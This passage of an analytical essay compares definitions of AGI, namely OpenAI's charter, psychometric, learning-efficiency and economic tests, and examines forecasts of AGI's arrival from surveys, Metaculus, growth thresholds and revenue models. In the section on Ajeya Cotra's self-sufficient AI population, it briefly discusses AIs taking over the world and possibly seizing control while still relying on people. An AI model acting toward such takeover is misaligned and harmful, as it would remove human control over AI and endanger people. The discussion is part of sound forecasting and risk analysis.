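- In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort, and the run cost about $26,000.
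- The Provider Adapter harness used context-management features that OpenAI had designed. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% at high reasoning effort, for about $19,000.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. Keeping its earlier work evidently helped Astra far more than extra reasoning did.

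OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists launch results of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score in that same harness, 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

There is a reasonable case for each of Astra's scores. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But a person playing the games doesn't lose their train of thought between moves, so the adapter is closer to human conditions in this respect. It may also be closer to how customers use the model. The higher score is more relevant to a definition based on paid work, because an employer would use whatever set-up worked best.

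In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, which undermines the view that such models only repeat what they have memorised. ARC Prize still writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

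### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, according to OpenAI; share of paid work missing | Not shown |
| $100 billion profit condition | Missing: no public estimate of what Astra alone could earn | Unknown |
| Suleyman's $1 million test | Missing: no published trial | Unknown |
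| Fridman's billion-dollar company | Missing: no known company that Astra built and runs | Not shown |
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Missing: no published trials by employers | Unknown |
| OpenAI's fifth level | Missing: no published test on the work of a whole organisation | Not shown |
| Levels of AGI | Strong results on many tasks, but no agreed set of tests | At least "emerging"; "competent" not shown |
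| DeepMind's ten faculties | Missing: no published results for all ten | Unknown |
| Psychometric definition | Missing: no published score | Unknown |
| Learning efficiency | 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize | Very strong on one kind of puzzle; AGI not shown |

The charter's plain wording includes physical work, which none of OpenAI's launch results covers. If remote work is as small a share of all work as Karpathy estimates, a system could excel at all of it and still not meet the charter's definition.

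Even for desk work, the evidence is incomplete. Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 18.1% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. But OpenAI's results include no score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. Snorkel AI also gives Astra a lower score than OpenAI does on Agents' Last Exam, perhaps because the versions or set-ups differ.

The psychometric score would be the most useful missing result, because the tests for it already exist. In August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the website for *A Definition of AGI* listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra would almost certainly beat GPT-5 in some areas, but its memory score is harder to predict. An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and his co-authors might regard this as another workaround, since Astra would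 be looking things up instead of learning them.

People drew opposite conclusions from Astra's launch. Forrester, a consultancy, reports in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the psychometric definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but thinks AGI has arrived and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says Marcus has since listed ten requirements in a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

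One critic quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* does not believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. This objection is a fair criticism of the charter, and of Levels of AGI until it has a test, but it is less fair to the psychometric definition, which specifies the abilities to test and the score required.

### The DAF-AGI assessment

In his 2026 preprint, Aguilera Briones graded the charter and its rivals with a framework called DAF-AGI. He marked each one low, partial or high on five criteria:

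| Criterion | Charter | Levels of AGI | Psychometric | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can evaluators test it? | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Does it require breadth? | Partial | High | High | High |
| Is it explicit about autonomy? | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
| Is the standard of comparison clear? | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Does it stay stable over time? | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

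The charter does no better than any of these three rivals on any criterion. Its mark for breadth is relevant to the inference from paid work to general intelligence, because the charter requires many kinds of work but lets whoever applies it choose the occupations. The psychometric definition fixes its ten areas in advance, so a developer whose model does badly on memory can't leave memory out.

Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to a claim he constructed, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based only on performance at chosen tasks could support the claim, but the psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions did not. Levels of AGI placed the systems at "emerging". He called the result under the economic definition "indeterminate" because there was no evidence that AI could replace workers broadly enough.

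Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring himself. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other evaluators would give the same scores. A reader who finds "most economically valuable work" too vague could reasonably give the charter a low score for testability.

His evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, so it does not measure Astra's abilities. His evidence on learning efficiency came from a 2025 competition whose best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. OpenAI now reports 95% for Astra on ARC-AGI-2. The test conditions may differ, but the 24% score can no longer support the claim that AI is bad at such puzzles.

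### AGI as a purely economic term

If AGI is only an economic term, there is no need to infer general intelligence from the ability to do paid work. The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, which compares AGI with a word processor, takes this view. It questions general intelligence as a scientific goal because people solve many problems with heuristics, which are fast but unreliable methods, and no heuristic is good for everything. This objection does not apply to AGI as a product.

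This defence is coherent and avoids most of the objections in this debate. A definition of this kind doesn't have to name a mental property, so it doesn't matter that it gives little weight to abilities nobody pays for. Defenders can also accept the thousand specialists as AGI, because an accountant replaced by a program loses her job whether or not the program could also have learned plumbing.

The post's one claim about how abilities fit together is that many intellectual tasks "come bundled". People who are good at one kind of task do tend to be good at others, which is why Spearman proposed a general factor. But GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, which suggests that AI's abilities are bundled differently. A technology could therefore take over one large group of jobs and still be far from able to do the next, even if people find both groups equally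 difficult.

Defining AGI economically also limits what anyone can conclude from its arrival. A government might want to retrain workers who had lost their jobs. If the AGI were a thousand specialized programs, the workers would be safe in new occupations until somebody wrote programs for those too. If it were a single system that learned as efficiently as people do, it could learn the new jobs almost immediately.

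## Economic thresholds as targets for forecasts

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to choose what counts as its arrival, and a small change of wording can move the date by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used two wordings to ask 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 when machines would be able to do everything people do.

One version was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about full automation of labor, which is reached when machines "could be built" to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116.

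These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation, read literally, should even be slightly easier to achieve, because it requires only that somebody *could* build the machines.

Slow adoption should not explain the gap either, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues also told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Some respondents may still have imagined employers replacing their staff, since "occupation" brings a workplace to mind more readily than "task" does.

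### How the survey could have produced the gap

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, gave the two versions to different participants. About 1,700 people answered the question on HLMI and 774 answered the one on full automation, so no participant had to reconcile the conflicting dates.

People in the full-automation group also answered other questions first. They predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and predicted a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a late date for all jobs. The HLMI group were not asked these questions, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention both differences but say they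 do not know what accounts for the gap.

The wording of the HLMI question also had a large effect on the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half gave the chance of HLMI by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgment. Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 90%, 60% and 0% chance of arriving by 2050. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast gives the milestone even odds by 2050, although two of the three think it will probably arrive by then. The choice of curve matters most for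 distant dates. Respondents who estimated probabilities usually did so for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so a date 93 years ahead depends partly on how the curve continues beyond the last year they considered.

AI Impacts published a fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the new dates, which the table compares with those from earlier rounds.

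| Year of answers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, which is good evidence that researchers' expectations have changed. But the 56-year gap between them is a good reason not to put much trust in either as a prediction. The latest answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and only about 10% of the people it invited had replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts drew on.

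### The 2026 panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of prediction. The survey defines AGI much more precisely than OpenAI's charter does. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system is compared with human performance in 2025 and may cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

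This target is easier than HLMI because it excludes physical work and allows the system to fail at one task in ten and to cost more than people. It is harder in one respect, since the system has to beat a professional near the top of each occupation. The experts' median was 2050, eight years later than the HLMI median in the latest AI Impacts survey, although on balance one would expect an earlier date for this target. The panel consists of different people, who answered a differently structured question, so definitions cannot explain every difference between forecasts.

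The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying 80% by 50% puts the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, and it passes 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore a poor summary, although this calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

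Making the panel its own judge gives the question a clear way to resolve, but each member then has to predict what the others will believe. A member who expected AGI in 2040 but thought her colleagues would take five years to accept it should answer 2045. Questions of this type are easy to misreport. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute corrected an error caused by this framing in an earlier report.

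Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, have been earlier. According to Grace and colleagues, the site's median forecast for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By late July 2026, the forecast for the first "general AI system" was October 2032. To qualify, one system must pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a model car. The forecast for "weakly general" AI, a separate question with easier tests and no robotics, was August 2028.

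None of these feats has to be worth paying for, so a system could pass without being able to hold any job. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar criticism in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil. They cite another Metaculus question, on "human-machine intelligence parity", that relies on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. They argue that such tests encourage developers to build systems that score well without being useful.

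| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, answers from 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2042 |
| Full automation, answers from 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at nearly all desk work, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
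| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a model-building task | October 2032 |

Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. In the poll, 22.3% said such a system already existed, and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is small, and each respondent had to decide what counted as "a wide range" of tasks.

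### Growth and other changes to the whole economy

A forecaster can look for a change in the whole economy instead of relying on lists of jobs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that the real benchmark was 10% world growth. Ben Mann, who proposed the hiring test, also treats world growth above 10% a year as a sign of transformative AI. At 10%, world output would double in just over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

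This threshold fits badly with the usual definition of transformative AI, which compares it to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. AI could therefore change the world as much as steam power and factories did without growth reaching 10%.

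High growth can also have causes other than AI. An economy that shrinks by 10% in a war and recovers fully the next year grows by 11% during the recovery. A usable threshold would have to require several years of growth above the previous peak, and even then economists would have to estimate how much of that growth came from AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts directly how important AI will be, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 (a technology of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, for a total 35% chance of an effect at least comparable to agriculture's. The same panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance that most members will agree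 by 2039 that AGI exists. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that some experts think AI could transform the world before it meets their definition of AGI.

Other forecasters also distinguish progress in AI from economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reports that the experts expected significant advances in AI by 2030 and associated the scenarios with the fastest AI progress with growth at levels not seen since the Second World War.

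### Whether AGI is a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan think that AGI is the wrong thing to forecast, however people define it. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it affected the war almost at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effects not to be immediate. They think AI will take decades to spread, as electricity and computers did, because firms, laws and customs all have to change. On this view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

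They think the charter's definition could be very useful to people who care about AI's effects, since AI that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would obviously matter. But they think it describes the state of the world, not a property of any system, so testing for it in a laboratory is "a category error". For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. They also doubt that evaluators could imitate the messy conditions of real jobs well enough to predict whether AI would meet the definition. People would therefore learn that it had done so only after it had spread through the economy.

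The medical example proves less than it is meant to. A hospital could have an AI design a trial, let doctors decide whether to run it, and compare the results with those of trials that people designed. This would test the AI's skill as a researcher without giving it power over patients. The doubt about imitation is better supported, since models that made money in vending simulations have struggled to run real shops.

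Their conclusion holds for outcome conditions, but a capability condition can give earlier warning. Suppose AI becomes able to do most office work in 2030 and employers take until 2040 to adopt it. A government that watched for the capability would have up to ten years to prepare, while one that waited for job losses would have none. The first government might still prepare for the wrong thing, because nobody would know in 2030 which employers would adopt AI first.

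Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this reply. They want early warning of AI that can rapidly improve itself, but argue that definitions of AGI do not capture this ability, since a system could have it without being AGI, or the reverse. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, which GPT-6.2 Astra met, is a narrower test of capability that a company can apply before AI has spread through the economy.

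Narrow capability targets also let forecasters learn from their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The experts had evidence within weeks that they might be expecting too little progress, far sooner than anyone could check a forecast for 2050.

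### Forecasting self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, tries to avoid the term AGI because she thinks it is too easy to water down. She proposes forecasting "a completely self-sufficient AI population" instead. This means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

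This target needs no rule for counting jobs or measuring pay. The AIs would have to do whatever work their survival required, such as repairing the power grid, mining quartz, making chips and putting up buildings. They would also have to find new materials and energy sources as old ones ran short. A system that excelled at every desk job but had no robots would fail immediately.

Cotra's definition requires deployment as well as capability. If AIs could run power plants but people still ran them, the AIs might not be able to take over in time. She considers this requirement an advantage because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own production as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical limits would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan expect adoption across the economy to take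 decades. Both views could be right, since chip factories and AI laboratories might automate much faster than hospitals and schools, but they imply very different forecasts for Cotra's target.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. She is interested in whether AI could take over the world. Self-sufficiency is relevant to that danger because AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon shut down too. But self-sufficiency would be a poor forecasting target for an employment ministry, because most workers could lose their jobs years before machines could run the whole chip supply chain without people.

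The definition is vivid, but nobody can test it directly, so judges would have to estimate how long the machines would last without people. Cotra expects a period in which robots and AIs do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining humans are replaceable. She also warns against waiting for clear self-sufficiency before taking safety measures, because AIs might seize control while still relying on people for physical work.

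### Revenue as evidence about the date

A forecaster can use revenue to estimate when a capability will arrive, even if revenue is not part of how the capability is defined. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the simplest method, which is to extend the growth of AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. In late 2025, the leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, which was growing by a factor of about 4.1 each year. If that growth continued, the total would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

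The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. If revenue grew 2.5-fold each year, which would still be extraordinary, it would reach $100 trillion more than three years later. The AI Futures Project, a research group, acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, and that it is unclear what revenue would count as AGI. It still gives the method some weight because AI, unlike those earlier technologies, could in principle do every kind of work.

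By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was using revenue in a more careful way. It wanted to date the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The method has three steps:

1. Measure how the leading AI developer's revenue has risen with the capability of its models. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores.
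2. Guess how much revenue the leading developer will have when the Automated Coder arrives.
3. Work out what capability score goes with that revenue, and use a model of AI progress to estimate when AI will reach the score.

The first step gives a formula:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / 15)

R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and capability score, and R and E are their values at a later date. Suppose the leading developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, and a forecaster guesses that the Automated Coder will arrive when that revenue reaches $500 billion. That is a tenfold rise, so the score has to increase by 15 points. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, this would take about one year. If the forecaster had guessed $5 trillion, it would take about two years.

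A tenfold error in the guess therefore moves the date by only a year in this example. If $500 billion in revenue were the *definition* of the Automated Coder, the same error could change whether the milestone counted as reached. If revenue reached $500 billion while AI companies still depended on human programmers, a forecaster who used revenue as evidence would conclude that the guess had been wrong, but someone who used it as the definition would have to say that the Automated Coder had arrived.

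The AI Futures Project lists several weaknesses in the method, including that revenue also depends on profit margin and the computing power a company uses to serve customers, and that it might not keep rising exponentially with capability. The group expects growth to slow, and uses a median growth rate of five to seven times a year. It gives more weight to a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, because it is clearer what speed-up the Automated Coder would bring. A third method extends METR's measurements of task length.

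All three methods gave similar dates, which the group calls a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same few people guessed the important values for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group has since published another forecast, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites as *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

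Revenue and capability do not always move together. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, included predictions for both. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one commenter notes that by the group's own estimate, AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, while the speed-up from AI had reached only 17%. Part of the shortfall in speed-up came from the group lowering its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Even so, anyone following only revenue would have thought the scenario was nearly on schedule.

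A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests a more specific signal, which is whether revenue from AI for coding will soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers. This ties the threshold to an occupation, but revenue could still understate AI's abilities if competition keeps its price far below an engineer's wage, or overstate them if companies buy AI to write software they would never have paid people to write.

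### Turning the $100 billion threshold into a question

"Will AI be able to earn $100 billion?" is too vague for a forecasting contest. A version that judges could resolve might be: "Before the end of 2035, will an AI system that runs new businesses make at least $20 billion in profit within 12 months, at 2026 prices?" A system that kept this up for five years would make $100 billion in total. The question would also need rules such as these:

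| Issue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cumulative or annual profit | $100 billion over five years, with $20 billion in any 12 months as sufficient proof |
| Type of profit | Operating profit, after running costs, wages and a year's share of the cost of training the AI |
| Price year | 2026 dollars, adjusted by the American consumer price index |
| Attribution to the system | Only businesses founded for the test count, with at most $1 billion in starting capital and no existing brand, customers or patents |
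| Human help | People may do physical work and sign documents where the law requires it, but may not choose products, set prices or correct the system's decisions |
| Evidence | Audited accounts and a complete log of what people told the system |
| Judge | Three experts with no financial interest in any AI company, whom the contest's organisers name before forecasting opens |

The 12-month rule is a compromise between a capability condition and an outcome condition. The system does not have to earn the full $100 billion, but it has to earn enough that the judges do not have to rely on a company's sales forecast. As with any threshold based on booked profit, AI could have the skill even if the answer is "no".

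Fixing the price year stops inflation from making the target easier to reach. With inflation of 3% a year, $20 billion in 2035 would buy only what about $15 billion buys in 2026. The rule on new businesses excludes most of the advantages that a firm like Google or OpenAI already has, so nobody has to divide an existing company's profit between its model and its brand. The rule would not exclude a program that made all its money from trading shares, so a test of broad ability would also need a limit on how much profit could come from one industry.

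Aguilera Briones offers a useful checklist for choosing a judge: who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, who outside the organisation can verify it, and who may revise the definition. The organisers of a forecasting contest should write and publish the rules, and nobody should be able to change them once forecasting has started. Naming the judges in advance would also avoid the gap OpenAI left when it announced its expert panel without specifying who would appoint the members.

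Suppose a system's new businesses make $25 billion in 2032, at 2026 prices, and the same amount each year after that. Under the rules above, the answer is yes, and the total after five years is $125 billion. If the question had required $100 billion in a single year, the answer would be no, because the businesses make only a quarter of that each year.

The rule on human help could reverse the answer again. Suppose the log records that employees cancelled hundreds of bad contracts and changed the system's prices every week. The answer under the rules above would then be no, because one cannot tell from the accounts what the system would have earned without those corrections. If the question allowed this kind of supervision, the answer would be yes with the same accounts.
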